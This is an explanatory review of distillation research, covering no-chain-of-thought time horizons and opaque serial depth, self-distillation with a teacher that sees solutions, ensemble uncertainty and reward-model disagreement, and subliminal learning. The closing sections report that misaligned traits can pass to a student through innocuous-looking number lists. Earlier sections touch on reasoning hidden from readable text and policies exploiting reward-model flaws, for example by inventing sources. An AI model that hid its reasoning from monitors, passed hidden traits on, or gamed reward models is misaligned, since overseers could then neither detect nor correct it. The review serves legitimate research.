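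A more recent result looks better for mathematics. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) tested a model that can reason at length before answering, and it averaged 67.7% on three sets of competition problems with this thinking mode on and 21.8% with it off. On-policy distillation from the same model with thinking on raised the thinking-off score to 55.7%, closing about three quarters of the gap. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it by only about one point, so the improvement came from the thinking teacher. But a model may still write out steps in its answer with thinking off, so the student may have learned to reason there rather than to solve the problems without written steps.

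### What models can solve without writing anything down

Other researchers have measured the time horizon of models that must answer immediately, meaning how long people need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics, with horizons doubling every nine months. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026) covered a wider range of tasks. It found a horizon of roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5 and doubling times of about eight to thirteen months, depending on the subject.

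Redwood Research compares this trend with an earlier estimate for software tasks, on which models could write out their reasoning. The horizon on those tasks doubled about every six months, twice as fast. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Redwood Research concludes that most progress since then has come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning inside the network. Neither study deliberately distilled reasoning into direct answers, so a student model trained for this might do better. In these results, ordinary training keeps increasing what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, though more slowly than what it can do with written reasoning.

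### Why the gap remains

A transformer passes each token through a fixed series of layers. If a model has 60 layers and must answer immediately, it can perform at most 60 layers of computation in sequence before its first answer token, however hard the question is. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of working, each token goes back in at the first layer, and the longest possible sequence grows to about 60,000 layers. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on an idea from Google DeepMind to develop a measure of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person could read, such as written reasoning.

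Training can make better use of the 60 layers, since a network may learn to recognize a pattern that would otherwise take many steps to work out. Greenblatt also found that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improved answers. Repetition gives the network more places to compute in parallel but doesn't lengthen the chain of sequential steps. The chess experiments suggest that depth matters up to a point. Among networks with the same number of parameters, those with 2 and 4 layers solved 55% and 41% of puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers all solved about 80%.

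A policy without search or written reasoning gives the same answer, or draws from the same probabilities, however long the operator is willing to wait. Search can benefit from extra time. MuZero trained on Go with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but its play kept improving when it had up to 10 seconds. An operator can therefore allow more search for an important move, and a reasoning model can write more when a problem is hard.

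### When a guarantee becomes a tendency

Some procedures improve results by enforcing a rule. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to remove illegal moves at every position in its tree. MuZero removes them only at the current position, and deeper in the tree it relies on its network, which quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. Considering an illegal move there wastes only a little search, and the program still enforces the rule for the move it plays.

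Without that last check, the model would only tend to follow the rule. Suppose an unaided model plays a legal move 90% of the time, a checker raises this to 100%, and a student trained on the checked moves reaches 99.9%. The transfer ratio is 0.99, which looks nearly perfect. But over 100 moves, the student has about a 10% chance of playing at least one illegal move, while the chance with a correct checker is zero. Average scores don't show this difference, which matters most where a single failure is serious.

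Language models have similar lapses on simple rules. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong version of the time-horizon post, GPT-5.5 can't reliably count down while replacing every multiple of 7 with a word without written reasoning, even for numbers below 100. People need far less than three minutes to tell whether such a number is a multiple of 7.

Developers can often distill a skill into a model and still use a separate program to check the model's outputs. Ruoss and colleagues' distilled chess model never plays an illegal move, because an ordinary program lists the legal moves for it to rate. This works when checking an output takes much less computation than finding a good one, as with the rules of chess or the format of a file. It doesn't work for a requirement such as "this move doesn't lose by force", because in most positions checking that requires the search that distillation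 was supposed to replace.

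## Why can a teacher that sees the answer make its student reason worse?

A model that can see the solution to a problem seldom checks its steps or tries another approach. A student trained to match that model also checks less, even though it can't see the solution. In mathematics this can lower accuracy, mostly on unfamiliar problems and in models that reason at length. Some changes to the training recover the lost accuracy. Much of the benefit that researchers first reported for such teachers does not depend on their seeing the solution.

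### One model in both roles

On-policy self-distillation is on-policy distillation in which the same model serves as teacher and student. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies it to mathematics. The student is given only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, is also given a correct solution and scores that attempt.

A distilled prompt is usually the same for every question, so a student can learn it once. When the teacher sees the answer, the privileged information changes with each problem, and the solution to one problem is of little direct use on the next.

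*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses a similar method, in which the teacher sees either one of the student's own successful attempts or the error message from a failed program.

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores only whether a whole attempt succeeded, while these methods score every token. Zhao and colleagues used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight attempts of up to 16,000 for reinforcement learning. Their smallest model's average on three mathematics competitions rose from 37.1% to 43.4% at its best checkpoint, while reinforcement learning reached 37.7%. The largest model scored about the same with both methods, at 64.8% and 64.0%. Hübotter and colleagues reported 48.8% on a programming benchmark, against 41.2% for reinforcement learning. Their students' answers on science and tool-use tasks were also less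 than a third as long. They regarded words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" as filler and counted their loss as a gain in efficiency.

### How "wait, maybe" becomes less likely

Suppose a student solving an equation writes "so x = 7. Wait, maybe I should check the sign." In the simplest version of the method, each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Treating "Wait, maybe" as a single token, the numbers might be:

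| Continuation after "so x = 7." | Student | Teacher with solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, maybe" | 20% | 2% | −2.3 |
| "Therefore" | 40% | 80% | +0.7 |

The teacher sees a solution confirming that x is 7, so it assigns a low probability to the student's "Wait, maybe". Training then makes the student less likely to write this again. On a later problem, the student's value for x may be wrong, and the student will more often continue without checking it.

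A teacher that sees the solution can discourage "wait" even when the student's attempt has gone wrong. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) shows an attempt that ended in a wrong answer, where a teacher with the solution gave the words "But wait" scores of −1.96 and −4.97. The second score means that the teacher's probability for the word was less than 1% of the student's. In an attempt that ended correctly, one "but" scored −12.70. These are selected examples, but the paper reports that a teacher without the solution generally supports such words.

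### What the student can copy

The student sees the same text whatever the solution says. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under forward KL, the best the student can therefore do is match the teacher's probabilities averaged over all the solutions that might have been in the teacher's prompt.

Suppose that, from what the student can see, the answer is equally likely to be 12 or 15. The teacher sees the solution and gives the right answer a probability of 100% each time, but averaged over both cases, it gives each answer 50%. The student therefore learns nothing about which answer is right, and a mismatch of ln 2, or 0.69, remains however long training lasts. If the teacher gives "wait" a probability of 2% under either solution, however, the student can match that exactly. It then learns to write "wait" as rarely as the teacher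 does, even though it lacks the solution that made the teacher confident.

*PAST* (2026) proves that a student may learn nothing even from a perfect teacher. In a version with ten coin flips, the task is to write ten results that are all the same. A student that writes them at random succeeds on average twice in 1,024 tries. The teacher has seen the last flip of the student's attempt and predicts that result at every position, so it would always succeed. But the last flip is heads only half the time, so the teacher's predictions average 50% heads at each position. The student already writes heads at that rate, so training doesn't change it.

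*DAPD* (2026) supports the view that the difference in information causes the harm. It kept the same teacher but let the student's side of the comparison see a complete answer too, and this preserved performance.

### Fewer doubts and more mistakes

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much a solution changes the way a model writes. They gave a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that it solved at most half the time, and counted ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" in its answers:

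| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Training the model on 800 of its own correct answers lowered its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when the model had written the answers without help, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the full solution in view.

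The second set of answers was also about six times shorter, so this experiment can't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of writing less. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) removed the doubt without showing the model a solution. It told two models to proceed without expressing uncertainty and trained each on its own correct answers. Scores on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%, differences of only two and four problems. Kim and colleagues also penalized the ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. Suppressed doubt therefore seems to be a cause of the decline, but probably not the only one.

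The student's reasoning got worse even with on-policy training. When the teacher's prompt included the full solution, the student's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly. Showing the teacher only the final write-up reduced the damage. Gradually updating the teacher's weights toward the student's increased it, probably because a more confident student then produces a more confident teacher.

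Kim and colleagues argue that Hübotter and colleagues got better results because their tasks were narrow. For example, the chemistry questions come in only six types, and a model that has practiced all six has less need to express doubt. When Kim and colleagues trained on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on those problems, and its answers were up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems it fell behind reinforcement learning. On competition problems outside the training set, students trained on fewer problems lost more accuracy.

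### Thinking models lose the most

Thinking models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often changing direction. Kaur and colleagues trained five of them by self-distillation with full solutions, and all five lost accuracy on competition mathematics. The smallest loss was 0.8 points and the largest was 6.4, from 37.2% to 30.8%. Two instruction-following models trained on number puzzles each gained 0.6 points. On the same puzzles, one thinking model lost 1.1 points and another gained 1.6, so the difference between thinking and instruction-following models is less clear there.

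A control experiment suggests that the teacher's access to the solution causes the harm. The smallest thinking model's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned from a larger teacher that saw only the problem. When the same teacher also saw the solution, the student's score fell to 35.0%.

Kaur and colleagues also counted branching points, positions where the teacher's most likely next token has a probability below 25%. Showing the teacher a full solution reduced the median share of branching points in a thinking model's text from about 8.3% to 3.5%. In an instruction-following model's text, the share stayed near 6%. The small student that learned from the larger teacher wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens when the teacher had seen the solution and 3.8 times when it hadn't.

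The damage depended on how long the student could write. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled students did about as well as the original models or better. They fell behind at limits of 32,000 tokens or more, where the original models used the extra tokens and the students stopped early. Their teacher had also written short responses, but it didn't need long ones because it could see the answer.

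The harm also depends on the type of privileged information, though researchers disagree about which type is worse. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, calls the final answer the riskiest type, because the student can't reconstruct it and the teacher has nothing left to work out. But Kaur and colleagues directly compared the final answer alone with a full solution and found that the answer did less harm.

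### Where the early gains came from

The researchers behind *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* repeated both of the original methods. The programming test of Hübotter and colleagues had used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation, with half of each problem's test cases held back during training. With separate problems for evaluation, the gains disappeared (changes in percentage points):

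| Model | Self-distillation, training problems with new test cases | Self-distillation, new problems | Reinforcement learning, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Self-distillation on one science also lowered accuracy on other sciences and tool use by 7 to 17 points on average, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly.

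The gains from Zhao and colleagues' method have a different explanation. In their main experiments, the teacher had two advantages over the student. It saw the solution, and it worked in thinking mode while the student wrote its attempts with thinking off. The re-examination tested these advantages separately. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B averaged 19.3% on competition mathematics before training. After training with a thinking teacher, it averaged 33.1% if the teacher had seen the right solution, 33.2% if it had seen the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% if it had seen none. The student had mainly learned to reason at length with thinking off, and showing the teacher a solution reduced the gain.

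Other groups also found that the content of the solution matters little. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a solution to another problem worked better than the right one on several benchmarks. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026), Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues gave the teacher a stronger model's reasoning, and whether that reasoning reached the right answer made little difference. Correct and incorrect reasoning changed the student's token probabilities in nearly the same direction, except at the final answer.

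### A good solver can be a poor marker

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested the teacher's abilities one by one at three model sizes. They first gave it problems that the same model had failed in all of 12 earlier attempts. They then tested whether its scores could pick out good reasoning. At a point just before a known error, the student wrote four continuations. The researchers selected one by the student's own probabilities and one by how much the teacher's probabilities exceeded the student's, and measured how often each led to a correct answer:

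| Model size | Hard problems solved without solution | Hard problems solved with solution | Success of student's choice | Success of teacher's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 40.5% | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| 4 billion | 1.1% | 64.2% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| 8 billion | 0.0% | 58.6% | 80.5% | 79.3% |

Seeing the solution greatly helped teachers of every size solve problems, but it reliably improved the choice of continuation only in the smallest model. When Qiu and Agarwal gave the teacher the beginning of an attempt that already contained an error, it identified the error at most about a quarter of the time, even with the solution. It could still usually continue from there to a correct answer. The teacher can apparently follow the solution to the end without working out where the student went wrong, which may be why it discourages "wait" even in a failing attempt.

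### Repairing the teacher's signal

A teacher that sees the solution can still help its student if training discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone. Qiu and Agarwal tested this method, called Purified OPSD. Their students finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original models, while students trained with ordinary self-distillation finished 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. Teacher and student both had thinking turned on, so without the solution the teacher would have been identical to the student and taught it nothing.

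*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026) instead changes the loss to reduce the influence of tokens that the teacher gives a high probability but the student gives almost none. Each token's weight is the square root of the product of the two probabilities, so a token with a probability of 100% under the teacher and 0.01% under the student gets a weight of only 0.01. The method also penalizes the student for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. On Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics benchmarks from 51.9% to 60.5%, while forward KL lowered it to 43.8%. Students trained with forward KL also often gave the same wrong answers across repeated attempts.

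Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, correct the teacher with two steering vectors. They found the first by comparing the teacher's activations where it reconsiders and then cites the solution with those where it reconsiders without citing it. The second separates sentence breaks followed by words such as "wait" or "let me check" from other sentence breaks, in text the model wrote without seeing a solution. They steer only the teacher, subtracting the first vector and adding the second while it scores the student's attempt.

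| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens | Answers that cite a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4% | 13.7 | 13.6% |
| Ordinary self-distillation | 52.5% | 13.9 | 66.7% |
| Self-distillation, steered teacher | 61.1% | 15.0 | 13.1% |

After ordinary self-distillation, the student justified its steps with phrases such as "the example solution uses", although it had no example, which is one form false confidence can take. (The count of such phrases wasn't zero before training, probably because it includes phrases like "the user said".) The rate of doubt words barely changed, unlike in Kaur and colleagues' experiments, so a student can lose accuracy without sounding less hesitant. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, likewise found that accuracy fell while answers grew 18% longer.

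Training with the steered teacher gave 31 more correct answers out of 360 than ordinary self-distillation, but only six more than the untrained model. On a third model, OLMo-7B, the student ended slightly below its starting point. Each vector alone helped, but left Qwen3-4B below its original accuracy. Prompting the teacher to double-check and not to mention the solution did worse than ordinary self-distillation.

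Chen and colleagues also steered the untrained model while it answered questions, and its accuracy hardly changed. That model had never seen a solution, so there was little for the vectors to correct. In the teacher, the vectors offset a distortion that the solution had caused, and the student kept the benefit without steering at run time. The researchers didn't test a steered teacher without the solution, so it is unclear whether the small gain over the untrained model came from the solution or from the steering.

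## What is lost when an ensemble becomes one model?

A student trained on an ensemble's average prediction keeps much of the ensemble's accuracy and sometimes nearly all of its calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The student loses information about how much the members disagree, which can show that an input is unlike the training data. Researchers can also train a student to predict this disagreement, but the student reproduces it only partly.

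### Why averaging helps

The members of an ensemble make somewhat different mistakes because they start from different random weights and usually see the training examples in a different order. If the true chance of rain is 70% and two models predict 90% and 50%, each is off by 20 points but their average is right. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the members share.

Training pushes the members of an ensemble towards the same prediction on inputs like the training data, but not on unfamiliar inputs, where each prediction depends more on the member's random initialization. Wide disagreement is therefore a sign that the training data doesn't support the members' predictions well.

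### Two ensembles with the same average

Suppose two ensembles estimate the probability that a photograph shows a cat. In the first, every member gives 0.5, perhaps because the photograph is badly blurred. In the second, half of the members give 0.9 and half give 0.1. The usual measure of disagreement is

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

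Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and for two outcomes it ranges from 0 (certainty) to 0.693 (an even chance).

| Members' predictions | Average | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

More training examples could settle the dispute in the second ensemble, but they wouldn't make the blurred photograph any clearer.

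A student trained on the average gets the target 0.5 in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. Training it on each member's prediction separately doesn't help. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, show that

average over members of KL( member ‖ student ) = disagreement + KL( average ‖ student )

The student does best by matching the average, as it does with a teacher that sees the solution. For the second ensemble, this leaves a loss of 0.368.

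### Students that learn the spread

To keep the disagreement, the student must output more than the average prediction. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) trains it to predict a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how the members' predictions are spread out. For two classes, the distribution is set by two numbers. If both are 1,000, nearly all members give about 0.5. If both are 0.28, the average is still 0.5, but the spread is as wide as in the second ensemble above. Training adjusts these numbers to make the members' actual predictions as likely as possible.

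They tested this with 100 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The last row of the table gives the chance that a picture from a different collection gets a higher uncertainty score than a CIFAR-100 picture, so random guessing would give 50%. The uncertainty score is the disagreement if the model provides it, and the entropy of the prediction otherwise.

| | Single network | Ensemble | Plain student | Dirichlet student |
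|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 30.4% | 26.3% | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| Spotting its own mistakes (higher is better) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 73.7 |
| Detecting unfamiliar pictures | 75.6% | 88.4% | 73.8% | 83.8% |

Both students kept a little over half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy. But the plain student, which learned only the average, was slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures than a single network trained without an ensemble. The Dirichlet student kept most of the ensemble's advantage in detecting them. Its lead over the plain student was smaller on the two other image sets, and it was never much better at spotting mistakes on familiar pictures.

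The distillation data also matters. The members disagree less about the pictures they all trained on than about new ones, so the training pictures give the student few examples of disagreement. When Malinin and colleagues added unlabeled pictures from another collection, the Dirichlet student's detection score rose to 86.5% and the plain student's to 80.6%. In a simpler experiment with points on a plane, a student without extra data predicted low disagreement in some regions far from its training data.

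Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, instead gave the student one output head for each member, on top of a shared network. Each head is trained to imitate its own member, and the disagreement between heads is used to estimate the disagreement between members. With a 50-member ensemble on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, Hydra classified 89.9% of pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for a plain student and 92.3% for the ensemble. However, its average disagreement on the test pictures was only 0.007, compared with 0.106 for the ensemble. Hydra's heads may stay so close together partly because they all start as copies of one head that has learned the average. A Dirichlet student reached a disagreement of 0.028 but was less accurate, at 87.3%. Hydra also needs 29% as many parameters as the full ensemble, while a plain student needs 2%. Tran and colleagues didn't test whether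 Hydra's disagreement can be used to identify mistakes or unfamiliar pictures.

*A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to models that predict a number, such as the strength of concrete. There too, a plain student could estimate the total uncertainty but not how much of it came from disagreement between the ensemble's members.

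### Calibration without disagreement

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. Calibration depends only on the final prediction. If a student gives a set of photographs a 0.5 probability of showing a cat, and half of them do, it is perfectly calibrated on those photographs, whether its teacher's members all predicted 0.5 or made different predictions that averaged 0.5.

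Calibration can therefore survive ordinary distillation, and in Reich, Mueller and Andrews (2020), *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction*, it did. They distilled the average of seven English-to-German translation models into one. Calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one:

| | Calibration error | BLEU |
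|---|---|---|
| Single model | 3.70% | 27.1 |
| Ensemble of seven | 1.02% | 28.7 |
| Student | 1.05% | 28.3 |

The student kept 99% of the ensemble's improvement in calibration and 78% of its improvement in translation quality. Not all of this came from the ensemble, because the student also trained partly on the human translations. The test sentences were also similar to those it had trained on.

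The plain student of Malinin and colleagues did much worse on CIFAR-100. Its calibration error was 8.2%, compared with 9.3% for a single network and 1.2% for the ensemble. The ensemble's members had probably become overconfident about their training images, and the student learned from their predictions on those same images. Adding the unlabeled images cut the student's calibration error to 1.9%, but similar additions didn't help on the other two image sets.

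### Thousands of classes

The Dirichlet method was hard to scale. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, couldn't get training to start converging on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, or on translation, where the model chooses each token from 40,000. With so many classes, nearly all have tiny probabilities, and the original loss is more sensitive to errors in those than in the likely ones, so training gets stuck fitting probabilities that hardly matter.

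One method first summarizes the ensemble members' predictions as a single Dirichlet distribution whose mean matches the ensemble's and whose spread roughly does, then trains the student to match that distribution under reverse KL. The summary omits how the members disagree, such as whether they split into two groups.

The method could be trained, but the results were mixed. On ImageNet, the student classified 77.1% of pictures correctly, about the same as a plain student. A single network reached 75.9% and the ensemble 79.0%. For detecting pictures of things outside the 1,000 classes, the ensemble's disagreement had a detection score of 62.7% and the student's had 53.2%, close to guessing.

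The translation results show most clearly what a plain student lacks. The models translate English into German, and the table gives detection scores for four kinds of unusual input:

| Input | Ensemble, entropy | Ensemble, disagreement | Plain student, entropy | Dirichlet student, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with scrambled word order | 83.7% | 97.4% | 79.5% | 97.1% |
| Transcribed speech | 67.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% | 78.5% |
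| German | 39.5% | 82.4% | 35.4% | 70.9% |
| French | 25.0% | 73.6% | 15.6% | 60.1% |

The plain student was usually more confident about French sentences than about English ones, perhaps because it copied the French words into its output. The ensemble's average prediction was also more confident about French, but the ensemble's members disagreed about French sentences, which revealed the problem. The Dirichlet student kept some of this disagreement. For detecting bad translations of ordinary sentences, though, its disagreement was no more useful than the plain student's entropy.

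### Students that disagree with their teachers

The student doesn't reproduce even the ensemble's average exactly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled five networks into one on CIFAR-100, varying the training images in many ways. The student that matched best chose the same class as the ensemble for only 86% of test images. In many cases, students trained to imitate a different teacher agreed with this ensemble nearly as often, so much of the agreement came from both models being right.

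Limited capacity wasn't the main reason the students failed to match their teachers. A student the same size as its teacher could in principle have matched it perfectly by learning the same weights, but it agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the training pictures after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Agreement reached nearly 100% only when the student's starting weights were at least three eighths of the way from random values to the teacher's. Distillation may therefore be easier for a language model that starts as a copy of its teacher.

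A rise in accuracy is poor evidence that a student has taken on its teacher's other properties, because a student can disagree with its teacher and still be accurate. In one experiment with a single network as the teacher, the students that matched it less closely were more accurate than the teacher. But among students of ensembles, the one that matched most closely was always the best calibrated. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement was below 100% in every case and that gains were larger where agreement was higher. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relationship between agreement and performance.

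### Ensembles in language models

Training several large language models is expensive, so researchers often imitate an ensemble by varying one model. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) gave Mistral 7B differently worded prompts for the same classification task and combined the answers. The student models distilled from this ensemble ran 11 to 36 times faster than it did and were about as accurate or slightly more accurate.

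A Dirichlet student trained on Amazon reviews could also detect film reviews as unfamiliar, with a detection score of 82%. Its teacher scored only 40% using entropy and 47% using disagreement, so the student can't have learned this from the teacher. Nemani and colleagues attribute the improvement to side effects of the training method and of the Dirichlet output. A student that detects unfamiliar inputs doesn't necessarily reproduce its teacher's disagreement, so researchers need to compare the student's output with that disagreement directly.

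Park and colleagues distilled an artificial ensemble into six small students instead of one. They made the ensemble by adding random noise to the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained three-billion-parameter students on its answers to school mathematics problems. When all six students trained on the same data, they ended up agreeing almost completely. Training each on a separate part of the data preserved more disagreement and cut the error in estimating the teacher's disagreement from 0.317 to 0.204. Separate data can't fully explain the improvement, because students that had separate data but also started from randomly altered weights had an error of 0.314. Six students with no distillation were just as good at picking out wrong answers, scoring 78.5% against 78.4% for the distilled students.

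*Dist2ill*, by Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2025), trains a language model to report its uncertainty in one pass. The researchers sample many solutions to each problem and count how often each final answer occurs. The student learns to write out the most common answers, each with some reasoning, while a small added network predicts each answer's share of the samples. This improves calibration, but the shares describe how much one model's answers vary, not how much different models disagree. An even split between two answers could come from either of the ensembles in the cat example.

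The best form for the student's output is unsettled. According to *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025), a smaller student that imitates the ensemble members one by one loses much of the uncertainty, and Dirichlet training is unstable. The paper proposes a Gaussian distribution instead.

### Ensembles of reward models

In alignment, the same loss matters for pessimistic scoring, which can use the disagreement among several reward models as its penalty. One such cautious score is the average of their scores minus the spread (here the standard deviation):

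| | Scores from four reward models | Average | Average minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer B | 10, 10, 4, 4 | 7 | 4 |

Answer B might exploit a flaw that only two of the four reward models have. A system that selects by the cautious score picks A. A policy trained to maximize the average score learns to give B, and it may do so with high confidence, because training rewards B's higher average regardless of how much the reward models disagree. In that case, the policy's own probabilities would not warn users of the disagreement.

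Training the policy on the cautious score teaches it to prefer A, at least on prompts like those in training. On a new kind of prompt, an operator running the ensemble could see that the reward models disagree about every candidate and pass the question to a person, whereas the policy would just answer. Distilling the four reward models into one that predicts their average removes this disagreement before the policy is trained, so nobody can calculate the cautious score during that training.

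A developer could give the policy an extra output that predicts the reward models' disagreement, as in the Dirichlet students. The image and translation results suggest that this would work only partly and would require training on unusual prompts. Keeping the reward models and having them score each answer before the user sees it is more reliable. Checking a distilled policy's single answer with four reward models takes four scores per question, compared with 64 for best-of-N with 16 candidates.

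Neither method catches an error that all the reward models share. If they learned from the same human ratings, and the raters were impressed by invented sources, all four might give an answer with invented sources a 10. Their disagreement would then be zero, and training on either the average or the cautious score would teach the policy to invent sources.

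## Can a trait pass through data that never mentions it?

A trait can pass through data that never mentions it, at least when the student starts as a copy of the teacher's model. If a model with instructions to love owls writes only lists of numbers, a copy trained on those lists will name owls as its favorite animal far more often than before. Researchers call this subliminal learning. The best-supported explanation is that the instruction works like a steering vector. It slightly shifts all of the teacher's predictions, including its numbers, and the student learns a similar vector because that helps it predict those numbers. Several groups have reproduced the effect, but its strength varies with the trait, the model and the details of training.

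### The number experiment

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría reran the original code on smaller models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), and the steps below follow that paper.

1. A system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, tells the teacher that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
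2. The teacher continues 30,000 short lists of numbers. A request might give 145, 267 and 389 and ask for up to ten more.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They train a copy of the original model on these lists, without the owl prompt.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

A control student goes through the same training with lists from a teacher that had no owl prompt.

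Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained on the teacher's numbers named its favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, against 12% for the control. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. It can be stronger in a small open model. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B chose cats in 3.1% of answers before training, 2.9% after training on numbers from a neutral teacher and 91.1% after training on numbers from a cat-loving one.

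Harmful traits can pass to a student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned model write the numbers and removed any with negative associations, but the student still produced harmful outputs. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the teacher was a Qwen model prompted to be malicious, and about 30% of the student's valid answers were misaligned.

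The trait is very hard to detect in any single list. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a trait teacher's lists from a neutral teacher's, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50. But the student trains on 10,000 lists, and slight differences can add up across them.

### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. If the teacher was made by slightly changing the weights of the student's starting model, the student's first small training step towards the teacher's outputs can't move it away from the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

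Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the reasoning. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J record how much each output in the training data changes when each weight changes. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs then changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

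Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

The square is never negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the training outputs. If Δ came from a small training step towards loving owls, a student step that overlaps with Δ also raises the student's preference for owls.

In a simple hypothetical example, a model has two weights, u and v, that both start at 0. Its owl score is u + v. Its number score, which sets how often it writes a certain number, is u − 0.5v. Training the teacher to express a love of owls raises both weights to 1.

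| | u | v | Owl score | Number score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Student, same model | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Student, different model | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The student trains only on the number score. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on that score, so the student reaches 0.5 with u at 0.4 and v at −0.2. Its owl score rises to 0.2, although nothing in its training concerned owls. In the last row, the number score is instead 0.5u − v, and matching the same number score lowers the owl score.

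The theorem assumes that the student and teacher start from identical weights, that the teacher has not moved far from them, and that the student takes a single small step. It doesn't give the size of the effect or cover the many steps of real training.

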